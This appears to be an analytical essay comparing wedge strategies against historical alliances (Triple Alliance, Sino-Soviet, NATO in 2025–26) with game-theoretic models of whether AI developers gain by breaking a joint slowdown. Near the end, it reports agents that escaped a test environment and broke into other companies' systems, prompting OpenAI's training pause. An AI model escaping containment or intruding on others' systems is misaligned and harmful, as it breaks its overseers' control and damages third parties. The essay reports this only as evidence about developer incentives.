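Political scientists call what Britain, France and Russia did to the Triple Alliance a wedge strategy. Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, defines wedge strategies as attempts to prevent a hostile alliance or break one up. He thinks the most important ones use selective accommodation, offering concessions or other inducements to one potential enemy to detach it from the rest. A state defending itself can use this to face only its main enemy, and an expansionist state can use it to keep its opponents from combining. His examples are Britain's failed attempts to win over Italy in the late 1930s and Germany's accommodation of the Soviet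 Union in 1939, which freed Germany to attack Poland.

In 1915 Britain, France and Russia had a great advantage in trying to draw Italy away from its alliance with Austria-Hungary. They could offer Italy Austro-Hungarian land, whereas Austria-Hungary could outbid them only by giving up its own territory.

Their offer also had a commitment problem. Italy had to fight first, and the others would have less reason to keep their promises once it had. Italy received less after the war than the Treaty of London had promised. Crawford (2021) argues in *The Power to Divide* that a state trying to split its opponents does best when its offer is credible, and that its own allies can obstruct such an offer. In 1915 Russia resisted some of Italy's claims on the Adriatic coast because Serbia wanted the same land.

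Threats can also divide an alliance, but they may push its members closer together. Crawford therefore considers rewards more effective. Izumikawa replies that states have used coercion often enough that it needs explaining. In his theory, states trying to divide an alliance usually prefer rewards but sometimes turn to coercion when they feel gravely threatened. The United States tried coercion against the Sino-Soviet alliance, and the results are still disputed.

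### The Sino-Soviet alliance and Korea

In February 1950 the Soviet Union and Mao Zedong's new government in China signed a treaty of mutual assistance. Each promised to help the other if it was attacked by Japan or any state allied with Japan. Because American forces were occupying Japan, this was in effect a promise about the United States.

The Soviet and Chinese governments shared an ideology but did not trust each other much. Stalin suspected that Mao was not loyal to Soviet leadership. The Chinese communists had won their civil war mainly through their own efforts. Mao often spoke of equality between communist parties, but he assumed that China was the best judge of what equality meant.

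The political scientist Thomas Christensen argued in *Worse than a Monolith* (2011) that this mistrust harmed the United States. The book is about coercive diplomacy, which White (2011), in a review, describes as the use of threats and assurances to influence enemies short of war. Coercive diplomacy needs assurances as well as threats, because an enemy that expects an attack whatever it does has no reason to give way.

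Xia, Brazinsky and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 11*, discuss the book with Christensen, who sees two ways in which a divided alliance is harder to deal with:

- Poor coordination can affect any alliance. If its members send late or contradictory signals, an opponent can't tell what would start a war or what would settle a dispute.
- Rivalry for leadership is a particular danger in a revisionist alliance, one whose members want to overturn the existing order. Supporting violence against that order is how members prove their devotion, so rivals compete to support it, and a small, aggressive ally can play them off against each other.

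Both were at work in the Korean War. Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, wanted to invade the South, but neither Stalin nor Mao wanted him to drag them into a war with the United States. Stalin refused to approve the invasion until January 1950, after the communists had won in China and the United States seemed unwilling to defend South Korea or Taiwan. Mao, eager to prove himself to Stalin, also approved it. Kim skilfully exploited the poor communication between Stalin and Mao.

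American signals were muddled as well. Christensen thinks that when the United States withdrew its troops from Korea in 1949, the communist leaders felt less safe, because they feared that a rearmed Japan would return to Korea. The withdrawal gave them an opportunity to attack, and they didn't want to wait because they feared Japan. This resembles Fearon's declining state, which attacks now because it expects to be in a worse position later.

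By autumn the United States was winning, and the communist side needed to deter it from crossing the 38th parallel into North Korea. The sequence of events shows how badly it coordinated:

- 15 September 1950: American forces land at Inchon, and the North Korean army soon retreats.
- 1 October: Kim finally asks for direct help. He writes to Stalin, not Mao. Stalin asks Mao for five or six divisions at once, but Mao hesitates because Stalin won't provide the air cover he wants.
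- 3 October: Zhou Enlai warns through the Indian ambassador that China will intervene if American troops cross the parallel. Moscow issues no such warning.
- 7–8 October: United Nations forces cross.
- 13 October: Beijing makes its final decision to intervene.
- 18–19 October: the first Chinese units enter Korea.

China thus made its final decision about five days after the advance, which a faster decision might have prevented. Christensen argues that a united alliance would have sent Chinese troops quickly and openly enough to deter the Americans. He may be right, but the American commander, Douglas MacArthur, dismissed Zhou's warning as "pure bluff", and it is hard to know what would have convinced him. According to the historian Chen Jian, officials in Washington saw the communist alliance as a monolith, so they watched Moscow, decided that it would not intervene, and concluded that China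 would not either.

The 1950 treaty did not get Mao the air cover he asked for by the time he had to decide whether to go to war. China fought anyway, which suggests that keeping American forces away from its border mattered more to China than the treaty did.

### Geneva and Vietnam

Moscow and Beijing worked together much better from about 1953 to 1957. They agreed to end the Korean War by negotiation, and Kim had to accept the armistice of July 1953. At the Geneva Conference a year later, they pressed the Vietnamese communists to accept the division of Vietnam. The Vietnamese had just defeated the French at Dien Bien Phu and did not want to settle for half the country, but neither patron would support them if they held out.

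By the mid-1960s China and the Soviet Union were rivals, and North Vietnam was in a much stronger position. Each patron wanted to show that it was the more revolutionary, so both increased military aid to Hanoi. Soviet leaders would have liked a negotiated settlement with the United States. In Christensen's account, the rivalry kept them from forcing Hanoi to accept one between 1965 and 1968, although the two patrons had done so in 1954.

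That comparison is the best evidence for his thesis, because the same party accepted a poor compromise when its patrons were united and refused one when they competed. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the French were leaving Vietnam in 1954, while the United States was later sending in more troops. In Korea, too, Stalin's death four months before the armistice may have mattered as much as better coordination.

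The historians in the roundtable by Xia and colleagues praise the book, but several question how much alliance politics can explain. Chen argues that Mao might have encouraged the war even without a Soviet rival. Mao's domestic policy became more radical after 1962, and a manageable crisis near the southern border helped him mobilise the country for the Cultural Revolution. Christensen answers that Mao's struggles for leadership at home and in world communism were two aspects of the same struggle.

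China's treatment of Soviet aid helps to separate the two explanations. Mao's government complained to the Vietnamese about accepting Soviet arms, and at times it delayed or blocked shipments across China. Christensen uses this against the view that Mao was simply defending China from the United States, because he would then have welcomed the arms. The obstruction is also hard to explain by domestic politics alone. Mao had little reason to obstruct aid to the side he supported if he only wanted a nearby war that was useful at home, but he did have a reason if he was competing with the Soviet Union for Vietnamese loyalty.

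Scholars also disagree about whether the Vietnamese communists gained from the split. Gregg Brazinsky cites the historian Odd Arne Westad, who considered it a setback for them, and Qiang Zhai notes that Ho Chi Minh tried to mediate in 1960. Christensen thinks they could use the rivalry to get more aid but feared it would turn into open conflict. That seems plausible and fits his view that such allies gain when their patrons compete but lose when the patrons fight.

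Other objections concern details. Michael Sheng observes that Mao began his campaign against Taiwan in July 1954 without first consulting Moscow. This makes the friendly years of 1953–57 a weaker example of unity. Zhai thinks that China courted Cambodia in 1960 mainly because of its rivalries with the United States and India, not because of the Soviet Union. Christensen replied that the reviewers' criticisms "are all correct" and that he had never meant alliance politics to be the only cause.

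Another of Chen's points counts more strongly against the argument about poor coordination. In 1965 China and the United States carefully signalled their limits to each other, and the Vietnam War did not become a war between them as the Korean War had. The warnings got through even though the communist alliance was badly split, probably in part because Washington had learned from 1950 to take a Chinese warning seriously without waiting for Moscow to repeat it. An alliance's mixed signals therefore do less harm to an opponent that knows the allies decide separately.

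Zhai also asks whether the Eisenhower administration's wedge strategy in the 1950s, which tried to divide the alliance by putting as much pressure as possible on China, was wise if a united alliance was easier to contain. Christensen's evidence suggests that the United States faced a more aggressive opponent for about a decade before it gained anything from the split. The gain came after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969 and the Nixon administration used the opportunity to approach Beijing. Brazinsky gives more of the credit to the diplomats, and Christensen agrees that the border conflict only created an opening.

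### NATO in 2025 and 2026

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, NATO members agree to treat an armed attack on one of them as an attack on all. Each then takes "such action as it deems necessary", so each ally decides what kind of help to give and how much.

Since 2025, European doubts have mostly been about the United States, NATO's strongest member. In February 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned that American priorities lay elsewhere and that Europe would have to look after itself. That December the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, missed a meeting of NATO foreign ministers, and two months later Hegseth missed one of defence ministers. WTOP News' *US allies at NATO focus on Europe* (2026) called two such absences in a row rare, although several European ministers publicly played them down.

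The dispute over Greenland was more serious. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Donald Trump would not rule out military or economic pressure to acquire it. In January 2026 he threatened eight European allies with tariffs over the island. He withdrew the threat within days, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte. Besides abandonment and entrapment, Denmark therefore had to fear that its most powerful ally might take some of its territory, a danger against which Article 5 is little help.

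Official statements remained firm. In May 2026 Rutte called the allies' commitment to Article 5 unshaken and acknowledged that some people had questioned it, according to Antena 3's *Mark Rutte promite un răspuns „devastator” în cazul unui atac asupra NATO*. In July the leaders, including Trump, adopted a summit declaration in Ankara reaffirming their "unshakeable commitment" to collective defence, according to Reporter.gr's *ΝΑΤΟ*. The Polish president said that Trump confirmed the commitment to him by telephone on 29 November.

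Three days later a reporter asked Trump whether he would defend NATO allies under Article 5. He answered, "they know what has to happen", and then talked about the money allies now spend. *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026), from Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, reported this answer alongside the telephone call. It relied partly on Clash Report, an online news channel, which also said that in August American officials had tied the guarantee to allies' loyalty. Rutte has said that NATO is deliberately a little ambiguous about when Article 5 applies, but that Russia knows where the red lines are. That ambiguity concerns which attacks would trigger a response, whereas Trump's answer left room for doubt about whether the strongest ally would respond at all.

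American deployments were just as hard to interpret. In the spring the United States cancelled the deployment of 4,000 troops to Poland, decided to withdraw 5,000 from Germany, and then announced that it would send 5,000 to Poland after all. In June it reduced, with immediate effect, its contribution to the NATO Force Model, the alliance's plan of which forces it can count on. *Rubio warns at NATO of rising risk the war will spread*, published by Infokava, a small site that relays other agencies' reporting, put the number of American troops in Europe at nearly 80,000. A review of their future, due by 1 December, had been delayed until 2027. European diplomats expected cuts of 5,000 to 10,000, a modest reduction, and a senior American official said no big changes were coming.

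### How the Europeans insured themselves

The other allies are spending more on defence, which gives them some protection in case the United States does less. In 2025 they agreed to raise defence and security spending to 5 percent of national income by 2035, including 3.5 percent for core military needs. According to Hirado.hu's *Mark Rutte szerint a NATO számíthat az Egyesült Államokra egy esetleges háborúban* (2026), Rutte said in June 2026 that European members and Canada had spent over $90 billion more on defence in 2025 than the year before, and that the Europeans were filling the gap in the force model. NATO later put the increase at $139 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *NATO faces shift as US pushes for ‘fairer’ security burden sharing*.

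Britain and Germany took over chairing the group that coordinates military aid to Ukraine, and allies now pay for American weapons that Washington once donated. The Dutch defence minister most emphasized a "no-surprise policy" agreed between Rutte and Washington, which let allies at least expect some warning of American decisions. Britain and France declared in July 2025 that they could coordinate their nuclear forces, but NATO still depends on the United States for its main nuclear deterrent.

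Washington had demanded higher European spending for years, so the increase is a way to keep the United States in the alliance as well as insurance against its departure. None of this, then, shows that the Europeans expect the Americans to leave. Doubt about the guarantee may even suit an American government that wants its allies to pay more. The danger, as Clash Report observed, is that the same doubt may lead Russia to test the guarantee.

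Rutte bases his case for American help on American interests. He argued in May that the defence of the American mainland begins in Norway, because Russian nuclear submarines that get past Norway can come too close to the American coast. In Henry's terms this is an argument for reliability, and a better reason for confidence than friendship. But it works best for Norway, and Estonia or Romania would need a different argument.

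### The Polish request

On 20 November 2026 three Russian cruise missiles came down in eastern Poland. Poland asked its allies to consider shooting down missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they reached NATO territory. A joint decision needed the agreement of all 32 members, and CursDeGuvernare's *Bruxelles* listed Romania, Germany and the United States among those that had signalled opposition. The Romanian president said shooting them down over Ukraine would make NATO countries "co-belligerents". After the foreign ministers met on 2 December, Rutte said there was no consensus.

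Rubio's position was less clear. He warned that the risk of the war spreading had grown, as PBS News' *Rubio warns against widening the Ukraine war as Poland seeks missile shootdowns* (2026) reported. But he also said he saw nothing controversial in Poland shooting down a missile over Ukraine if it coordinated with Kyiv, according to Deschide.md's *NATO, divizată în privința dorinței Poloniei de a intercepta rachetele rusești*. Poland could therefore act, but it would not know who would support it if Russia retaliated.

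The allies' doubts also affected smaller decisions. Article 4 of the treaty lets any member call for consultations when it feels threatened. Infokava, citing diplomats who spoke to Reuters, reported that uncertainty about American support kept European countries from using it. If that is right, they may have preferred to leave the American promise untested rather than risk a weak response that everyone could see. Infostart's *NATO-ügyi közléssel érkezett Orbán Anita* (2026) reported that Rutte did not think this caution would encourage Russia, since Moscow knows what NATO can do. Russia's knowledge of NATO's strength does not settle the matter, because the allies are unsure whether the United States would use that strength.

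Outsiders can exploit such doubts. *Countering Chinese and Russian Alliance Wedge Strategies* (Lee, 2022) summarises a discussion of Chinese and Russian efforts to weaken American alliances. In late 2026 Russia was threatening Poland, Romania and Bulgaria while its president held a friendly meeting with Trump in China. This resembles selective accommodation, with Russia rewarding the United States, the member whose absence would matter most. That doesn't prove Moscow planned it, and Trump had his own reasons to seek an end to the war. By December the alliance had not split. Its members were spending more and had publicly reaffirmed their promise, but they disagreed about how much risk to run for one another.

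### What the cases share and where they differ

In each alliance, at least one member wanted or disputed another's territory. Italy wanted Austrian land, China and the Soviet Union fought over their border, and the American president wanted Greenland. Having a common enemy did not end these disputes, and in 1915 the Entente won Italy over by promising it Austrian land.

A treaty's formal status was a poor guide to its strength. Italy renewed the Triple Alliance the same year it promised France neutrality. China and the Soviet Union were still formally allies when their soldiers fought in 1969, because their treaty ran until 1980. NATO's reaffirmation in Ankara by itself is therefore weak evidence of the alliance's strength, and the forces that the United States keeps in Europe are better evidence.

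NATO differs from the other two alliances. The member whose commitment is in doubt is its strongest, and the others cannot quickly replace it, whereas the Triple Alliance's partners could plan to fight without their doubtful member, which was the weakest. NATO also has shared planning and regular ministerial meetings, which make it easier to notice a partner's retreat early. Poor coordination, which is part of Christensen's thesis, can still trouble any alliance, as NATO's mixed messages about Polish shootdowns show. His argument about rivals who compete in aggression concerns revisionist alliances and does not apply to NATO, where most members are trying to avoid a wider war.

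All three alliances rested mainly on promises to fight, whereas AI developers who agree to a joint slowdown promise to hold back. The nearest parallel is Geneva, where two powers that distrusted each other restrained a third party because neither offered it a better deal. When they began to compete for its loyalty, they could no longer restrain it.

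## Whether a developer gains by breaking a joint slowdown

A joint slowdown is an agreement among frontier AI developers or states to delay or limit the development of more capable AI systems. The agreement mainly needs penalties if a party would gain more by racing while the others hold back than by joint restraint; otherwise, it mainly needs to reassure each party that the others will comply. Several formal models of the AI race give different results on whether a party would gain by racing, mainly because their assumptions differ about how likely a catastrophe is, whom it would harm, what the winner gets and how far ahead the leader is.

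### The first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. If any team causes a disaster, every team is left with nothing, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in restating the model.

*Racing to the precipice* finds that a disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams and the enmity between them grow, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, it also finds that a disaster becomes more likely when the teams know more about each other's capabilities.

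A simple case with two teams shows how this can happen. Suppose the winner gets 1 if its AI is safe, the loser gets nothing, and each team can trade safety for speed one for one. The leader is ahead by 0.2, and both teams know it. If the leader chose full safety, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. To rule this out, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.2, which means an 80 percent chance of disaster. A leader that was ahead by 1 would not need to cut its safety at all. Knowing the size of the lead is therefore most dangerous when the two teams are close.

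The teams in this model can only choose how careful to be. Because they cannot agree to wait, the model doesn't directly show whether such an agreement would last.

### RAND's two games

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, comes closer to that question. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military.

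The model has two identical countries, each assumed to be able to steer its own companies. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which stands for misuse, loss of control or war.

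| A country's expected payoff | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B) but costs c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the cost is larger, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, which has the same structure as the assurance game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2, and a country gets 6 if both sides keep the agreement. At a cost of 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7, so it breaks the agreement. At a cost of 3, it would get 5, so it prefers to keep the agreement.

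The model's key assumption is that each country bears the full cost as soon as either accelerates. Once one has accelerated, the other can't reduce the harm by holding back, so it does better by 2 if it accelerates too, however terrible the catastrophe. A country therefore holds back only if its confidence that the other will hold back is at least the gain divided by the cost, which is two-thirds at a cost of 3 and one-fifth at a cost of 10.

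*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players race no matter how large a shared disaster would be. RAND's table gives the same result if each country is sure the other will accelerate, because the harm from the disaster then counts equally against both of its options. But if both might hold back, the size of the disaster matters.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI until it does. If careful development earns more during that time, an agreement can survive even when a country would gain by accelerating in a single-round race. Commercial pressure can have the opposite effect. Suppose each round has a 90 percent chance of ending without AGI, and a country that accelerates alone earns 0.2 more per round than one that keeps to the agreement.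 In the example above, with countries that choose one pace and stick to it, the cost of disaster would then have to exceed 3.8, instead of 2, for both to keep the agreement. A company that earns money from each new model has this kind of reason to race even if it doesn't expect to build AGI soon.

### Where the dilemma ends

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, responds to people who think no agreement could hold. One of them, Hunter Ash, had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50 percent, because a side that stops building cannot retaliate if the other secretly continues.

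In the essay's model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If only one does, that side wins the race, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner gains as much as the loser loses, but there is some chance that the winner loses control of its AI, which is a disaster for both.

Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −10 and disaster −90. The last column below shows how confident a side must be that the other will hold back before it will hold back itself.

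| Chance of disaster | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −4.5 | −14 | None is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −9 | −18 | 100% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −18 | −26 | 44% |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −36 | −42 | 17% |

If the probability of disaster is 5 percent, a side gains 5 by breaking the agreement, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, the side loses 10 by breaking it, so the game is an assurance game. The change happens at the probability q where racing alone is worth the same as joint restraint, so 10(1 − q) = 90q and q = 10 percent. The essay gives the same figure for a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good.

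This ratio is the most important assumption. If disaster were only as bad as winning is good, the crossing point would be 50 percent. Ash's position therefore depends on placing a very high value on winning or taking a fairly mild view of disaster. One reader of the essay suggested that winning could be worth a great deal to a leader who expected superintelligence to save him from ageing and death. That seems a fair objection, because the people who decide might not weigh the outcomes as the public would.

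The essay also correctly points out that the crossing point doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. But the worse losing is, the more confidence each side needs in its rival. If the harm from losing is 30 instead of 10, a side that puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent needs 62 percent confidence in its rival instead of 44. Fear of a rival's victory can therefore keep a race going even when neither side would gain by breaking an agreement.

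The essay concludes that in an assurance game a treaty strictly needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will comply. That confidence is hard to reach near the crossing point, though. At an 11 percent chance of disaster, each side must be about 90 percent sure. More participants also make it harder. Suppose a developer has four rivals, any one of which can ruin the agreement by racing, and each independently holds back with a probability of 80 percent. All four then hold back only 41 percent of the time, less than the 44 percent needed in the third row.

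### When disaster is worse than losing

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) go further in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, arguing that a state's self-interest can favour a moratorium on superintelligence, under some conditions even if its rival races. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, and one that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1, and if the winner takes all, losing to a safe rival is worth 0.

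They express the cost of disaster as a ratio to the value of a safe win and let that ratio exceed 1, so that disaster can be worse than losing. Armstrong and his co-authors had not allowed for this. *The Selfish Moratorium*, the team's plain-language account, explains the reasoning by contrasting a nuclear warhead, which mainly harms the enemy, with a superintelligence outside human control, which also threatens its maker.

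Their model has four possible "worlds":

- Preemption: both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than disaster.
- Trust: each would pause if it were sure of the other, as in an assurance game.
- Safe Harmony: each would pause whatever the other did.
- Subversion: the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds for the cost of disaster. Winning matters less in the second row, and the winner is less certain in the third.

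| Assumptions | A pause by both can last above | Pausing is best even against a racer above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The size of the lead strongly affects whether an agreement could last. Suppose the harm from disaster is set at 2 and there is little uncertainty in a winner-takes-all race. Two equal states are then in the Trust world, and an agreement between them could last. If one of them is far enough ahead to have an 88 percent chance of winning an even race, they are in the Subversion world. The frontrunner would pause anyway, but the laggard would race because it would otherwise almost certainly lose. Assurances about the frontrunner's good faith would not help, since the laggard already expects it to pause.

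Unlike RAND's countries, a state in this model can sometimes do better by pausing alone, because a state that pauses can still win and its victory is always safe. The result depends largely on that assumption, which is generous and fits careful development better than a moratorium. If pausing meant really stopping, a state could hardly win while its rival kept going, and pausing alone would look much less attractive.

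The 15 percent is also highly uncertain, as the article acknowledges. It is based on surveys of AI researchers. The article is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in 2025.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from a disaster is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, a summit declaration by 28 countries and new government safety institutes. These are decent evidence of growing concern but weak evidence about payoffs, since a government can set up an institute and still want to win. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, they don't claim that the major powers have crossed the threshold, and they say current investment suggests that these powers still see more to gain than to lose.

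Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates of racing may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) criticises the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for apparently assuming that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. If a rival might attack before the winner can use its lead, a developer can expect to gain less from winning and has less reason to break an agreement.

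### Firms that care about profits

Although states may care about survival, a company's shareholders may care mainly about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit. Each can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of that research. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

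Pacing means keeping capability level with safety. Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half the maximum speed. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. A firm that races while its rival's path stays the same gains 0.5 × 2 = 1. The outcome depends on how these two numbers compare with the risk of disaster that racing brings, which the authors also measure as a rate:

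- Below 0.5, both firms racing is stable, and they cannot keep to a safe pace permanently.
- Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are stable.
- Above 1, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

The middle range resembles an assurance game, because both firms prefer pacing but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races. The leading firm gains a short period of safety but loses its lead, and earns slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

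In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they have no deal to break. This makes the situation neither an assurance game nor a prisoner's dilemma. The public might still want a slowdown, because the firms count only their own lost profits. Reassurance and better monitoring would not produce one, and somebody outside would have to make racing less profitable for both firms. According to the paper, pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms cared about losses to the rest of society. Faster progress in safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less growth by keeping pace with it.

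Secrecy matters in the middle range because a firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build a lead, and its rival will respond too late to remove it. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing can then last only if the detection lag (the time between breaking an agreement and being found out) is short enough.

This seems to contradict the older result that information makes a race more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use the news that a rival is close only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can react to what they see, so a firm gains less by cheating openly. A joint slowdown is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, because its members can resume training if another member does. Even so, the older result gives some reason to share evidence of compliance without revealing exactly how close the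 laggard is.

### Pledges with sanctions

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied developers who can promise each other to be safe and face sanctions only if they break that promise. They simulated 100 developers who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Safe development is slower and more expensive, but unsafe development may end in a disaster in which the careless developer loses everything it has gained.

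When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the formulas divide the risk of disaster into three ranges. Below about 33 percent, developers do better by taking the risk, both individually and as a group. Above about 78 percent, they do better by working safely, both individually and as a group. In between, they would do better as a group if everyone worked safely, but the careless ones tend to win and others copy them.

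Sanctions against all unsafe work reduce carelessness in the middle range, but they can also suppress useful risk-taking in the lowest range. Voluntary pledges largely avoided this problem because developers that openly refused to pledge went unpunished. Developers willing to pledge behaved unsafely towards those that refused, so refusing gained a developer little in the middle range. Sanctions slowed developers that broke their pledges, but if punishing slowed the punisher just as much, some pledge-breakers survived in the population. Sanctions from an outside institution had much the same benefits as sanctions from other developers.

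These results are encouraging for enforceable pledges, but they depend heavily on who suffers the disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) introduced the underlying model, in which only the unsafe player bears the risk. If a disaster would also destroy the careful developers, they could not safely leave a reckless rival outside the agreement. The model also has many players copying the most successful ones, which only loosely describes how a few frontier developers decide.

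### When two developers disagree about the risk

Both RAND's team and Roussel and colleagues assume that the two sides see the same risk, and they leave differing perceptions to later work. This is a serious gap, because disagreement about risk can make two completely honest developers distrust each other.

This example uses the payoffs from the table with a crossing point of 10 percent. Developer A thinks a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in disaster, and developer B thinks 5 percent. A expects to lose 10 by racing alone, so it wants to hold back if B does. B expects to gain 5, so it will break any agreement that carries no penalty.

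Suppose each developer assumes that the other shares its estimate. A thinks B is in an assurance game and needs only reassurance. B thinks A is in a prisoner's dilemma and would gain 5 by cheating, so A's call for a slowdown looks to B like an attempt to make rivals stop, and A's sincere warnings make B more suspicious. If A delays and B races, A may decide that B lied or is greedy, although B acted on an honest estimate.

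Both developers may race even if they agree on the risk. If both put it at 20 percent but each is fairly sure that the other puts it at 5 percent, each expects the other to race. Both then race, and each has an expected payoff of −18 instead of 0. Each would hold back if it thought there was at least a 44 percent chance that the other shared its estimate, provided that a rival with that estimate would hold back too.

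Disagreement can also lead both developers to race when both estimates are above the crossing point. Suppose A's estimate is 20 percent and B's is 12 percent. A will hold back only if it is at least 44 percent confident that B will too, while B needs 81 percent confidence in A. If each is 70 percent confident at first, A will hold back and B will race. Once A works this out, it will race too.

The doubt in these cases is about facts, so proof of good character would not help much. Evidence about the danger, such as a test of whether a model can escape its safeguards, would help if both developers accepted it. Abraham and colleagues similarly expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries have common knowledge of the risks. But shared evidence can also end a slowdown. If it persuaded A that the real risk was 7 percent, both developers would want to race.

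Each side also has reason to distort its estimate of the danger. A developer that is behind gains time if it can frighten the leader into slowing down, while a leader that wants to keep going may play the danger down. Fudenberg and Koh mention a related concern from critics, who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect established firms and their profits. Someone who thinks the risk from AI is small will find this concern more plausible than someone who thinks it is large.

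### Evidence about real developers

The models show what would follow from certain payoffs, but there is much less evidence about what the payoffs actually are. In 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that the signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", and called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. The petition fits an assurance game just as well, because a player that holds back alone does worst in both games. The games differ in whether a laboratory would still race if it were sure that the others had stopped, and the petition doesn't show whether it would.

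Stated estimates of risk are a little more informative. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent or more. Sam Altman has said only that the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called it probably non-negligible. If Amodei and Musk thought disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, they would be at or beyond the crossing point, but perhaps so close to it that they would need great confidence in their rivals. Altman's and Hassabis's remarks are too vague to place them. All four were also talking about AI in general, not estimating how much a company would add to the danger by breaking an agreement.

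Researchers disagree about the risk as well. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers in which 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. With the payoffs used above, roughly half of the field would therefore see a prisoner's dilemma and the rest an assurance game.

The money at stake favors racing. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to expectations about AI at roughly 40 percent, and reported fears that a slowdown by American companies alone would give China the lead. But China may not have quite the same goal. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States concentrates more on the most advanced models and China more on spreading their use. If so, China might gain less from breaking a slowdown than Americans fear, although it would also gain less from joining one.

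Developers' conduct is better evidence than their statements, and one case doesn't fit the simplest prisoner's dilemma. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its model training in the summer of 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into other companies' systems. In RAND's model, a player never holds back alone. But a developer whose agents attack other companies also endangers its own business, and Han's model includes this kind of harm to the careless developer. A company can have good reason to stop for a few weeks to protect itself and still plan to race as soon as it thinks its systems are safe.

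## What costly acts reveal about intentions

Two developers in an assurance game will both hold back if each is at least two-thirds confident that the other will. Promises rarely create that confidence, because a developer that secretly plans to race will promise restraint as readily as an honest one. Hearing such a promise therefore should not change anyone's opinion of the developer making it.

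Public appeals have a poor record for this reason. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute called on every laboratory to pause training for six months, and tens of thousands of people signed. No laboratory paused. According to Lawfare, this was because none could be confident the others would follow. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for slower progress. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. To learn which of the four meant it, a rival has to look at what each company gave up afterwards.

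### Sinking costs and tying hands

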